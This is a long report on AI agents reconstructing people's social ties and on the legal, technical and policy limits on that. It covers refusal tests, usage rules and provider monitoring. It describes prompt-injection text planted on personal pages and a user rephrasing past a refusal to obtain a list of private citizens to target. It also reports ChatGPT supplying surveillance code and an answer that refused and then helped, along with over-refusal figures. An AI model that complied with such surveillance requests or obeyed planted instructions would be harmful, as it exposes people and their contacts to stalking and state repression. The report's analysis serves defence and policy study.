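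The GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", so people can keep an address book without a legal basis for each entry. A jealous former partner who orders a dossier and shows it to nobody could try to rely on this exemption. The EU's Court of Justice reads it narrowly, and in 2014 refused to apply it to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street. A dossier on someone outside the household might fall outside the exemption for the same reason, but the person it describes is unlikely to complain if she has never heard of it. The exemption does not cover the company that supplies the agent.

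### Who counts as a journalist

If applied in full, these duties would make investigative reporting nearly impossible. A reporter looking into a minister's ties to a contractor would have to notify both of them and consider their objections before publishing. Article 85 therefore requires EU countries to make exemptions for journalism where privacy and free expression conflict. Each country writes its own exemptions, so protection varies.

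The EU court defined journalism broadly in *Satamedia* (2008), under the law that preceded the GDPR. A newspaper had used Finland's public tax data to print the incomes of about 1.2 million people, town by town, and a sister company let anyone look up a person's figures by text message. The court held that journalism means disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public, in any medium, whether or not for profit. It left the Finnish courts to apply this test, and they decided that publishing the register on such a scale was not journalism. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of the publisher's freedom of expression.

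In *Buivids* (2019), a Latvian man filmed police officers while they took his statement, then posted the video on YouTube. The household exemption did not apply because anyone could watch the video. The court held that posting it might still count as journalism, even though he was not a journalist, if his sole aim was to inform the public. It added that not everything people post about others qualifies.

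Both rulings depend on what a person does with information, so a volunteer investigator can qualify without a press card. A detective who writes a dossier for one client would struggle to qualify because the public never sees it. The case is less clear for someone who publishes an official's family tree and calls it accountability. The Finnish outcome suggests that scale matters, and that a reporter who examines one official's ties has a much stronger claim than a website that maps the ties of a whole town from equally public sources.

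Reporters have still faced disputes despite the exemption. In 2018 Romania's data protection authority asked the investigative outlet RISE Project how it had obtained documents connected with a leading politician, and warned of fines of up to €20 million. Such a threat can delay a story or frighten a source, even if the newsroom would eventually win.

### Free speech and public facts in the United States

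American courts give much more weight to the freedom to repeat what is already public. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a broadcaster pay damages for naming a rape victim whose name appeared in open court records. In June 1989, three months after it let the government withhold the rap sheet from reporters, the court ruled for a newspaper that had published another victim's name from a police report (*Florida Star v. B.J.F.*). The government may therefore withhold a compiled record, but it can rarely punish someone for publishing lawfully obtained, true facts of public significance.

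Free-speech protection also covers some commercial uses of data. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of records showing which drugs doctors prescribed. The Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. A company that sells dossiers could make the same argument, but it would not always win. In 2021 an Illinois judge let a suit against Clearview proceed despite the company's free-speech defence, because the state's law regulated how the company captured faceprints.

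In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, because the call concerned a public matter and he had played no part in the recording. The ruling helps a reporter who receives a leaked database, but it helps much less if the reporter paid someone to steal the database or if it only reveals who Nora's partner is.

Most American limits apply to particular uses. A company that sells background reports to employers must follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires reasonable procedures for accuracy and lets people dispute mistakes. These protections matter because nearly every dossier contains an error. California rules that took effect in January 2026 add rights for people whom automated systems assess for jobs, housing or other significant decisions, and businesses must comply from January 2027. Neither the Act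 nor the California rules cover a person who orders a dossier on someone out of jealousy.

Laws against doxxing usually depend on intent. Since January 2024, Dutch law has made it a crime to obtain or spread someone's identifying details to frighten them or cause them serious trouble, with a maximum sentence of two years. California has let victims sue since 2025. Such laws should rarely affect reporters, who seldom intend to frighten anyone. They do little against forum users whom the police cannot identify, or a reader who keeps a dossier private and whose intent is hard to prove.

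The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating collection. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that build face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, but it has no equivalent ban for dossiers compiled from text.

### California's deletion system

California has tried to reduce the supply of data by letting residents tell every registered data broker to delete their records in a single request. Its privacy agency, CalPrivacy, opened a website for this, the *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP)*, in January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. Jackson (2026), in *California's Privacy Delete Button*, reports that more than 600 brokers receive the requests, which repeat every 45 days so that the records don't return. Before DROP, people had to find each broker's form, and reporters found 35 brokers that had hidden theirs from Google's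 results.

Few people have used it so far. ABC7 Los Angeles' *California's Delete Act forces brokers to erase personal data starting Aug. 1* (2026) reported that more than 300,000 people had signed up by July, less than 1% of the state's roughly 39 million residents. If Nora lived there and her 150 contacts were typical, about one of them would have signed up. A broker might delete Nora's record and still list her among her aunt's relatives, because it is hard to match a deletion request to a name alone in someone else's file.

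The agency does punish brokers. According to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*, a Virginia company agreed to pay $36,400 for registering late and to honour deletion requests. At the legal rate of $200 a day, that amounts to 182 days' delay. The state has also continued to legislate. In September, CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) announced a further measure by Josh Becker, the senator who wrote the original law.

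The system has large gaps by design. California's definition of personal information excludes much lawfully public information, including government records, and a company that collects data directly from its own users is not a broker for that data. Deletion therefore does not remove Edith's obituary, the race results or Tomas's payment feed. Services that sell stolen records are unlikely to register.

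Reporters would be moderately affected. They often use brokers to find a phone number or check whether two people have shared an address, and they would have to go back to public registers for some of that. An agent would lose the same data, but the December agent's 78% score came from all its sources combined, so it doesn't show how much worse the agent would have done without brokers.

### Rate limits, login walls and scraping suits

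Casoria and Romano describe four layers of protection on social networks: users' privacy settings, restrictions on official data channels, defences against automated collection, and legal terms. Instagram, X and TikTok accounts are public by default, while LinkedIn shows more of a profile to closer connections. Casoria and Romano consider the layers other than privacy settings increasingly fragile, because language models can extract facts from ordinary pages without using an official data channel.

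A rate limit restricts how many pages one visitor can open in a given time. Suppose a site allows each account 500 pages a day, and an agent needs 50 pages per person. One account can cover ten people a day, so a town of 100,000 would take about 27 years. With 1,000 accounts, it would take ten days. The limit's strength therefore depends on how well the site detects fake accounts. A stalker with one target would never reach the limit. The profiling agent that Chen and colleagues built used an average of about nine source pages per volunteer across the whole web.

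A login wall hides pages from anyone without an account and keeps many of them out of search engines. It also changes how the law treats scraping. The analytics company hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit, and LinkedIn told it to stop in 2017. A federal appeals court held in 2022 that collecting pages open to everyone probably did not break the main US law against hacking. Later that year, however, the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a ban on further scraping.

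In 2024 another Californian judge rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data, holding that Meta's terms did not forbid collecting public pages while logged out. A login wall therefore gives a platform a stronger legal claim as well as a technical barrier, so platforms have a reason to put more pages behind one.

Reporters bear much of that burden. A newsroom that opens an account accepts the terms under its own name and can lose the account or be sued, while a harasser using a false name risks only the account. Meta's own agent, Muse, doesn't face these barriers on Facebook, so a login wall there can increase Meta's advantage. Facebook created the same imbalance in 2019 when it restricted Graph Search for outsiders.

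### Websites that turn away AI agents

Some websites now block visitors that identify themselves as AI. To measure how often this happens, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, requested the same pages as an AI agent and as an ordinary browser, within a minute or two of each other. In the main test, the two requests differed only in the name the visitor gave. They also fetched each page three times as a browser, to allow for adverts and headlines that change by themselves.

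Of 4,705 popular sites, 74% served the normal page to a visitor that identified itself as ChatGPT's page reader, 5% served a different page and 21% refused it. Only 0.5% refused a visitor that identified itself as the browser Firefox. 5.7% refused a bot with an unfamiliar name, so the sites were mostly reacting to names they recognised.

| Type of site | AI page readers refused, popular sites | Unfamiliar bot refused, popular sites | AI page readers refused, less popular sites |
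|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 26.3% | 11.5% | 12.8% |
| News and media | 21.7% | 5.5% | 11.3% |
| Education | 20.3% | 2.7% | 10.5% |
| Social networks and forums | 19.4% | 4.3% | 2.1% |
| Software and documentation | 11.5% | 3.4% | 5.0% |

Refusals could prevent an agent from finding ties that depend on several sources. The agent needs both the obituary and the payment to conclude that Tomas is Nora's partner. If each page independently had a 21% chance of refusing the agent, the agent would read both only 62% of the time. At 10%, which is closer to the rate on less popular sites, it would read both 81% of the time. But many ties can be found in more than one way, and another page might name the couple outright.

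The protection depends mostly on programs identifying themselves honestly. Some sites refused a program but admitted a full browser on a person's connection. When the same program gave a browser's name, between 61% and 69% of those refusals disappeared. The remaining sites reacted to something else, such as software that did not behave like a full browser.

The figure of one in five also overstates how often sites block a commercial assistant. Chen, Chen and Karray had relied on imitations of the companies' agents, so they asked Anthropic's real agent to fetch 180 pages that their imitation had been unable to fetch. It retrieved 77% of them. Sites blocked only 2%, and the agent declined to fetch another 14%, for example because the site had asked bots to stay away. Many sites evidently block visitors that claim to be a known agent but can't prove it.

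This arrangement favours large companies. Sites admit a well-known chatbot when someone uses it to ask about a neighbour, and they also admit a harasser's tool that hides what it is, but they may block a newsroom's own research tool that is honestly labelled. Chen, Chen and Karray want sites to accept signed proof of identity from any operator. Honestly labelled tools would then no longer be at a disadvantage, but a signed agent could still compile a dossier.

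Their results provide little evidence about social media profiles, because they tested only home pages and up to two linked pages per site, and skipped logins and searches. They also found that sites seldom wrote text only for AI visitors, though they cite a 2026 report of a defamatory biography that only AI agents received. Someone who read only the agent's summary would have no reason to suspect that human visitors saw a different page.

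### Decoys and hidden instructions

People who can't keep an agent out can try to mislead it. Researchers in the December 2026 study planted harmless, reversible falsehoods about one volunteer. 爱范儿 reports that they thanked an imaginary girlfriend in a paper's acknowledgements, changed the volunteer's birth year and home town on social media, and slightly altered the dates of an internship on LinkedIn.

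The agent compared these claims with other sources and wrote in the dossier that the volunteer was deliberately using light obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, with the agent spending 5% more of its budget on checking. That would be $5 on an average $100 dossier. If such costs added up, it would take 20 invented partners to double the price.

The invented girlfriend may have worked slightly better because a relationship is harder to disprove than a date. A school record can contradict a false birth year, but a woman with no online presence could just be private. A test with one volunteer and a few mild changes can't show that every decoy would fail. A larger campaign that put false traces on sites other people control might work better, but it would also mislead friends, employers and reporters. If the invented girlfriend shared a name with a real woman, an agent might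 add that woman to the volunteer's graph.

Chen and colleagues tested two cruder defences. One added text to personal pages telling a language model to ignore its task, and the other added fabricated facts. A defence succeeded if the agent produced unusable output or accepted a false fact. With three of the four models, neither method ever worked. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, each worked 0.23% of the time, and the combination never did. Their agent reads, filters and compares pages in separate stages, so one strange paragraph is unlikely to disrupt it. They tested only one agent, and a simpler one might be easier to fool.

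### What deletion leaves behind

People cannot hide their social ties well by deleting their own accounts, because other people post so much of the evidence. Deleting all of Nora's accounts would remove none of the five traces about her. Antipov notes that the December agent's unexpected finds came partly from what volunteers' relatives and acquaintances had left online.

Nora could ask those people to delete their posts. If four people have each posted something that reveals her relationship, and each has an even chance of agreeing to delete it, the chance that all four agree is 0.5^4, or about 6%. Institutions may be even less willing. Chen and colleagues quote a Chinese student who did not want the university to publish their photo and course in articles about competitions. A teacher responded with a pep talk, and the university published the details anyway.

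Copies of a page may also survive in web archives and on mirror sites after its owner removes it. Chen and colleagues found AI search services that still displayed profiles after people had deleted the original posts. When the researchers reported such problems to the platforms, only one indicated that it intended to act.

Evidence can make an erasure request more persuasive. Chen and colleagues gave volunteers the list of pages their agent had used and helped several of them file requests. They report that publishers removed the original material and later copies, but don't say how many requests failed. Some volunteers also stopped using the same identifiers on different sites, which makes their accounts harder to connect but doesn't prevent a relative from writing their full name.

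Publishers could do more to limit this data than the people they write about. Chen and colleagues suggest that publishers remove hidden data from files, stop linking people's profiles automatically and use initials where a full name is unnecessary, but they did not test these measures. Of 49 PDF files their agent collected, 15 openly named an author and the software used, and 7 of 49 images still carried hidden details such as the creator or location.

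Removing hidden location data from party photos wouldn't hinder reporters much in most stories, though investigators sometimes need it to verify where a picture was taken. Replacing names with initials or erasing photos would hinder them more, because a photo like the one of Nora with Ilse at a summer party could, in another town, show an inspector with the builder whose work she approved. The GDPR lets a publisher refuse erasure where free expression requires it, but a small club that receives a stern letter may find it easier to delete the photo.

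## 2023–2026: what models are told to refuse and what they do refuse

A publisher can limit a trace only before anyone collects it, but the maker of a language model can still intervene when a user asks the model to investigate someone. OpenAI required developers to register the applications they built on its models until November 2022, and it combined its rules into a single set in February 2023. The current version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November.

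### Rules about information and rules about purpose

OpenAI bans attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without their authorization. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans compiling dossiers on people "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm". It also bans tracking a person's "associations" without consent, including by analysing data already collected.

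Suppose a stranger asks a model to name the partner of Nora, the invented hydrologist. Under OpenAI's rule, whether the model should answer depends on whether the relationship counts as private when an obituary and an open payment feed together reveal it. The usage policies don't define "private". The 2024 and 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, were clearer. Models were not to give out private or sensitive information even if it was available online, though they could give a public official's office phone number.

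Under Anthropic's rule on dossiers, whether the request is allowed depends on why the stranger wants to know, which the model usually can't see. The rule on associations could cover a map of Nora's friends whatever the stranger's reason.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Permits profiling | Permits tracking and analysis |
| Journalism | No general exception | Exempt, unless used for a banned purpose |
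| Public figures | No general exception | No general exception |
| Police and intelligence work | Needs OpenAI's approval | No tracking without consent, though some government contracts can change the terms |

Anthropic exempts journalism only if the work is not "used for the purposes prohibited above", and those purposes include tracking a person's associations without consent. A reporter who maps a minister's business contacts does that. Anthropic presumably means to protect such a reporter, but the wording doesn't settle whether the exemption applies. OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners case by case, which might suit a large newsroom better than a freelancer with a deadline.

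A third Anthropic rule prohibits compiling profiles for sale or for other people without the subject's agreement, but only when the profile serves another use that the policy prohibits. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* is stricter about some of the contents. It bans using agents to build profiles based on people's sensitive characteristics or "personal circumstances", a phrase that could easily include a marriage or an estranged father.

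Most of these limits are not new. Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, from August 2025, reworded the rules on law enforcement and kept the restrictions on surveillance, tracking and profiling. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* describes most of the latest changes as clarifications, with new examples drawn partly from surveillance misuse the company had seen over the past year. Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026) reports that journalism is no longer on the company's list of high-risk uses, which helps newsrooms because those uses carry extra requirements.

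Other companies' rules varied more in detail. Google's December 2024 policy banned tracking or monitoring people without their consent, but allowed exceptions for educational or documentary purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighed the harm. In 2025, Meta's terms for its downloadable Llama models banned inferring private or sensitive information about people without a legal right to do so. xAI's 2025 policy simply banned violating a person's privacy. In December 2025, its chatbot, Grok, still gave a journalist the home addresses of private individuals, so a company's rule is weak evidence of what its model will do.

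### Fifty-five plain requests to ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, Ayana Hussain and Nicholas Vincent put 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to ChatGPT between March and May 2026. The tasks ranged from planning camera networks to profiling individuals and mapping their social graphs. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the requests, or 60%. An automated classifier rated 57% of the same answers as substantive guidance.

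ChatGPT assisted with two of seven requests for complete automated surveillance systems, the category where it helped least, and with six of seven requests about physical infrastructure such as cameras. The published figures imply that it assisted with 17 of the 26 requests to target individuals, write surveillance code or infer private traits. These three categories are the closest to reconstructing someone's social ties.

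ChatGPT answered one of these requests by writing a program to log a chat group silently, extract the names of people and organisations, build a social graph and rank the most influential accounts. Another request concerned a government tool for suppressing protests. ChatGPT first declined to help identify dissidents, then described how such a system would identify organisers and map their networks. A test that checked only for an opening refusal would have counted this second answer as safe.

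The 60% applies to this set of requests, not to surveillance requests in general. The researchers developed the requests with help from Claude and reviewed each one by hand. They deliberately included some that might be ordinary technical work, such as a facial recognition system for several cameras. They made each request once, without logging in, and OpenAI did not disclose which version of the model answered. They asked for one-paragraph answers, with or without code, so the test measured whether ChatGPT would explain a method, not whether it would carry out an investigation or whether one based on its advice would succeed.

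The study's 70.6% figure for requests to target individuals can't be compared with this 60%, because the 70.6% also includes requests written to get around safeguards.

In earlier tests of working agents, Gemini refused to collect professors' contact details, while the models that researched people for phishing emails never refused that part of the job. When Lermen and colleagues asked an agent to identify 33 scientists from their interviews, it named 11 people. The researchers counted the other 22 as "refusals or abstentions", so it is unclear how often the agent refused the task and how often it failed to find anyone. The difference matters to someone trying to stay anonymous, because a later model may succeed where this one failed.

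When OpenAI released its web-browsing agent deep research in February 2025, it said in the system card, a report on the model's safety, that it had trained the model to refuse requests for things like a private person's home address, even when the address was online. However, a model that withholds an address might still list the person's friends.

Larger refusal tests can also miss requests that are hard to judge. SocialHarmBench has 585 requests in seven categories, including surveillance, but Hussain and Vincent note that its designers excluded any request that could plausibly be harmless. This makes the answers easier to score, but it leaves out questions such as who a particular woman's partner is, which a stalker, an old friend and a solicitor handling her grandmother's will could all ask in the same words.

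### Harmless steps and hidden purposes

A user who asks for a dossier on an ex-girlfriend, Nora, "so I can make her regret leaving" has given the model a good reason to refuse. But the same user could ask separately for the results of a half-marathon, a summary of an obituary, the names in a photo caption and a comparison of two people called Tom. Millions of people make requests like these for ordinary reasons, and no single request shows that the user is looking for Nora.

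Suppose such a job takes five steps, and a cautious model refuses 2% of requests like these at random. It would refuse at least one step in about 10% of jobs (1 − 0.98^5). To interrupt half of all such jobs, it would have to refuse about 13% of the steps, since 0.87^5 is roughly 0.5. It would also refuse 13% of the people who wanted help with an obituary for a family history. Even that rate would stop half the jobs only if users gave up after one refusal instead of asking again.

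Li's work on the scientists' interviews had already shown this weakness. Providers can instead look for the pattern across many requests, but to do that they have to review what their users do.

The main attraction of agents is that a user can hand over the whole job at once, but a request for a complete dossier on a named person reveals more about the user's purpose than a request to summarise one page. A user who has to divide the job into smaller requests to avoid a refusal loses some of the time the agent would have saved.

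The user's purpose is harder to discover. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have. The company wants them to be exceptionally helpful while avoiding unsafe and unethical actions. When those aims conflict, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response that is best across the whole group.

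The suggestion is sensible, but it requires a guess about who is asking. If 1,000 people ask for a private person's relatives and only 20 mean harm, the model has to weigh serious harm to perhaps 20 targets against a smaller loss to the 980 other people asking. It would help to know whether the 20 were violent former partners or nosy neighbours. Nobody has published a count, so the model or its developers have to estimate.

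Asking users to explain their purpose is of limited help because a false explanation is easy to invent. A stalker can say he is a reporter, while a reporter working on a sensitive story may prefer to say nothing, so a rule that relied on stated purposes would favour the stalker.

### Models that run without a provider

A refusal also constrains users only while they depend on the company whose model refuses. Developers of open-weight models publish the models' numerical parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy and train it to stop refusing. As of December 2026, the best of these models are some months behind the leading closed ones.

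That lag limits how long refusals alone can keep a new ability from a determined user. If it were six months, an investigation that only a closed model could carry out this December would be possible with an open-weight model by next June. Open-weight models have already caught up for simpler profiling. AutoProfiler got its high scores on personal traits using GPT-4, which the best open-weight models surpassed long ago.

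A downloaded model still needs data to search and agent software to run it. The developers who made doxxing tools for an online forum set these up, but a jealous man who turns to a chatbot probably won't. Refusals can therefore prevent harm by people who act on impulse or have little technical skill, even if refusals barely delay an organised group.

### Whether an assistant should investigate people at all

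After studying dossiers, Paleka and colleagues concluded that AI companies should treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a priority for preventing misuse. 爱范儿 reports that the researchers want companies to test whether a model can conduct such investigations before releasing it, as companies do for cyberattacks. The comparison is reasonable because both abilities improve as models get better at long, multi-step tasks, and in both cases the person harmed has no say in the model's release.

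In the study's final questionnaire, 42% of participants said that AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, 14% said they should usually help, and 44% chose neither. If nearly all of the 89 people who completed the questionnaire answered this question, about 37 favoured refusal and 12 favoured help, a difference too large to be explained by chance.

The survey's participants may not represent the general public. They had just read thousands of words about their own families and homes, which probably made them more wary than most people. But they had also agreed to let researchers investigate them, so they may have started out less worried about privacy. They answered as subjects of an investigation, and someone who has spent ten years looking for a brother might answer differently. The question also concerned profiling in general, and a participant could want assistants to refuse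 a stranger's request about a neighbour but help a reporter investigate a minister.

The argument against refusal is that some people have good reasons to search. Reporters map companies and officials, and buyers check who really owns a supplier. Adopted people look for their birth parents, and relatives separated by war look for one another. A woman may want to know before a first date whether the man is married or has a history of violence. These people would lose the most from a broad refusal because, unlike wealthy clients, they can rarely afford a private investigator.

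Reunions are the hardest of these cases for those who defend free search. A birth mother may have told nobody in her current family about the child. An agent that finds her has also found her husband and other children, and a message sent to the wrong person can't be taken back. An adoption agency or tracing service can first ask her whether she wants contact, though this takes longer and the answer is sometimes disappointing.

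Refusals can also block legitimate work. In Ko and colleagues' tests, an instruction to protect privacy more than halved Claude's completion rate on requests about a particular customer. Pre-release tests should therefore count the legitimate requests a model refuses as well as the harmful ones it accepts.

An invented comparison shows why both counts matter. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help finding someone's contacts, and 20 of them intend harm.

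| | Strict model | Lenient model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests refused | 90% | 70% |
| Share of legitimate requests refused | 60% | 10% |
| Harmful requests stopped | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 588 of 980 | 98 of 980 |

The strict model stops four more harmful requests and blocks 490 more legitimate ones, or about 120 for each extra harmful request it stops. That may be justified if the four would have led to an assault, but probably not if they would have led to an awkward message. A company that published only the first row would make the strict model look better without showing how many more legitimate requests it blocks.

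These requests differ too much for a model to refuse them all or help with them all. The strict model is the better choice when a request could lead to someone being assaulted at home, but the lenient one is better when the possible harm is embarrassment for a company director.

### A graded rule, applied to four requests

A model could weigh the target's public role, the kind of tie, the depth of the search and the user's stated purpose. A public role would justify a deeper search, but only into ties connected with that role. Searching for family, romantic or political ties, or for anything that reveals where a person sleeps, would need a stronger justification than searching for commercial ties. Deeper searches would also need a stronger justification because they expose more bystanders.

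A model can't check a user's stated purpose, so it should give more weight to an admission of bad intent than to a claim of good intent. It should give no help to a user who admits to wanting revenge, and a user's claim to be a reporter should make it only slightly more willing to help.

| Request | Target's public role | Kind of tie | Depth of search | Stated purpose | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
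| A minister's business partners | High | Commercial | Several companies and years | To check for a conflict of interest | Help |
| An ex-partner's new address | None | Former romance, current home | A single fact | To return some belongings | Don't locate the person; suggest another route |
| A company's hidden owners | Limited to the company | Ownership | As many layers as necessary | To find out who is responsible for a building | Name the owners, leave out their homes and families |
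| A protester's friends | Little or none | Friendship, possibly political | Dozens of people | "Research" | Decline |

The minister is the simplest case. The public has a strong interest in knowing who profits from a minister's decisions, and company records exist partly for this purpose. A model should help even a user who gives no reason, because citizens don't have to explain why they are checking on their government. If one partner turns out to be the minister's cousin, that family tie is relevant too, though the minister's daughter and her school friends are still irrelevant. If the user then asks about the cousin's wife, the model should apply the rule again to her, because otherwise a search that began with a minister could gradually spread to a whole family.

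A shallow search for an ex-partner is no safer than a deep one, because a violent person needs only one correct address. The user may well be telling the truth about the belongings, but a mutual friend could return them without revealing the address, and a court or solicitor can usually arrange for legal papers to reach someone. Refusal would be hardest on someone who fled an abuser and wants to know whether he has moved nearby. A model should not locate him either, since he could tell the same story about her, but it can help her contact the police or a domestic abuse service and plan for her safety. In England and Wales, people can also ask the police whether a partner has a violent past. These routes are slower than a search, and they sometimes fail.

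Owning a company is a role that can justify scrutiny of that ownership, even when the owners are hidden and unknown to the public. A tenant with no heating has a good reason to find out who owns the landlord, and the search may have to go through several holding companies. It should stop at the owner, unless there is evidence that a relative holds the shares on the owner's behalf. The rule would need an exception for a company that runs a women's refuge, because the names of the people behind it could lead an abuser to the building.

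European law is more cautious about disclosing ownership. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the public access to registers of companies' real owners, because it interfered too seriously with the owners' privacy. The court accepted that journalists and groups fighting money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information. A registrar can ask applicants to show such an interest, but a chatbot has only what the user tells it, so a model that followed the court closely would have to refuse some tenants.

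The protester's presence at a public event may justify reporting what happened there, but not listing the protester's friends, who may not have attended or even agree with the cause. If the protester has 150 ties, one answered request could expose 150 people to an employer, a hostile group or the police. Saying that the request is for research shouldn't change the response, because any of those users could claim this as easily as a sociologist could.

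A reporter might ask a narrower question, such as whether a rival company pays the protest's main organiser. The model could help with that, because the organiser has a leading role and the possible payment is directly relevant to that role. It could search for the organiser's employers and funders without collecting the names of people photographed beside the organiser.

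## 2025–2026: monitoring misuse and verifying reporters

Account-level monitoring means that the company running the model reviews a user's activity across many requests. The company usually has a record of earlier requests that a model judging each request alone lacks, for example that the same account asked about forty other protesters last week.

Monitoring starts with classifiers, programs that score text for signs of misuse. Anthropic runs them on users' messages and Claude's answers, before or after the answers reach the user. To find patterns across interactions, Anthropic has used Clio, which groups large numbers of conversations by theme, and hierarchical summarization, which summarises single interactions and then summarises the summaries. A summary of 200 lookups that each seemed innocent could show that they all concerned one woman. Investigators examine the suspicious cases,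 and the company can then warn the user, restrict the account or ban it.

OpenAI also looks for patterns of behaviour. Its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that much of the abuse it found involved "gray zone" tasks, such as translating text or changing code, that could be innocent or harmful depending on the context.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can detect attempts to unmask people, because each step of their own system looked like ordinary use. Their doubt is convincing for a single target, but less so for an operator who repeats the same steps on thousands of strangers, unless the operator spreads the steps over several companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) warns that people who misuse AI may do this, using different models at different stages. A provider can also link much less activity when someone never logs in, as was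 the case for Hussain and Vincent in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*.

### What the companies have caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes surveillance operations the company disrupted between January and July 2026. In one, a user working in Chinese used other software to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, then had Claude match identities across platforms, map networks and identify Uyghurs in Syria who might be open to recruitment. The user looked specifically for people with relatives still in Xinjiang, because the Chinese authorities could put pressure on those relatives.

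Other cases involved profiling on a larger scale. One Chinese office that monitored religious communities had replaced teams of analysts with an AI assistant and produced thousands of investigations a month. Its targets ranged from cardinals to private citizens, and its templates had a section for leverage over each one. An Iran-linked user ran an automated tool that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora.

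Monitoring caught some misuse that refusals had failed to stop. Claude refused one user's request for a weekly report on domestic unrest, but the user rephrased it and got guidance that named ten private citizens for interrogation, close monitoring or similar treatment. Anthropic banned the account only after the user had received the list.

OpenAI's profiling cases are smaller. In 2025 it banned one user who had asked ChatGPT to find the organisers of a petition in Mongolia and another who had asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government. ChatGPT returned only public information, which did not identify the organisers or the funders. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on users who had researched Voice of America hosts and used screenshots of one person's LinkedIn profile to write a flattering offer of paid work. OpenAI could not tell whether they had sent the offer. *PRC-linked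 influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an account whose operator wanted a system to collect posts by "key persons", similar to the protest monitor in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2025).

A reporter could easily have sent the same request about the X account, since who funds an anonymous political account is a normal subject for a news story. OpenAI banned the user because the user appeared to have links to the Chinese government. The decision depended on who was asking, which a system for verifying reporters would also have to establish.

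In 2025, OpenAI called its evidence on China "a limited snapshot" that suggested individual users rather than institutions. A year later, Anthropic described a local state security bureau that had turned its Claude workflow into a manual for colleagues. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) presents this as a shift by governments. There may be such a shift, but the two companies' reports are poor evidence of it because the companies have different users and choose which cases to publish.

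Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. Nearly all its surveillance cases involve states or their contractors, so they don't show how well monitoring would detect, for example, a man looking for his former wife. Anthropic also doesn't report how often it misses profilers or investigates innocent users. In the surveillance cases, it describes bans, better detection and sharing intelligence with partners and authorities, but doesn't mention warning the people profiled.

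According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts from July to December 2025, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. It reversed about 3% of the bans that users appealed, or 0.1% of all bans. Neither figure is an error rate, because most banned users didn't appeal. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 47,000 bans were mistaken, but the number may be lower because many of the users who didn't appeal may have been spammers who opened another account instead. The company doesn't break the total down by type of misuse, so the number of accounts banned for profiling people is unknown.

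A ban also stops only what runs on the provider's computers. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covered about 25 million SIM cards and could write a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic banned the consultant, but the platform kept working because it ran on local models.

### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a service has 100 million users, and 10,000 of them use it to profile people abusively. Its monitoring flags 90% of these users and only 0.1% of everyone else.

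| | Users | Flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Everybody else | 99,990,000 | 99,990 |

Of the roughly 109,000 flagged accounts, 8% belong to misusers. If the provider banned them all automatically, it would ban 11 innocent users for each misuser. For 90% of bans to be correct while still catching 9,000 misusers, the provider would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to one user in 100,000.

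Human review makes bans much more accurate. If reviewers confirmed 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, the provider would ban 8,100 misusers and about 2,000 innocent users, so 80% of the bans would be correct. At 15 minutes per account, the review would take about 27,000 hours, and staff would read the activity of almost 100,000 innocent users.

Some groups of users would be wrongly flagged more often than others. If 50,000 of the users are reporters who regularly investigate people, and the classifier flags a fifth of them, then it flags 10,000 reporters. That is more than the 9,000 misusers it flags, even though the average false-alarm rate is still 0.1%. A reviewer can quickly clear someone who was researching a family tree, but a reporter who has mapped a contractor's relatives is harder to clear because that work resembles profiling.

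A provider should therefore investigate a flag before banning the user. It could pause the task, ask the user about it, or block searches for private addresses while someone checks. An immediate ban makes sense when a user has threatened somebody, because a threat is much stronger evidence than a classifier's score.

### Signals that could separate the cases

The number of targets is the most obvious signal of misuse, but the reporters who traced politicians' Venmo friends lists also had dozens of targets. Unlike those of the Iran-linked operation, the reporters' targets held public posts. A better measure would count private individuals who are not connected through a company, an event or a public office, especially if the user applies the same template to each.

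Counting how many people a user looks up can miss a stalker, who may have only one target. Repeated questions about one private person over weeks would be a stronger sign of stalking, particularly if they move from the person's work to a new address or a new partner. Reporters also ask about the same person repeatedly, but that person usually has a role in the story.

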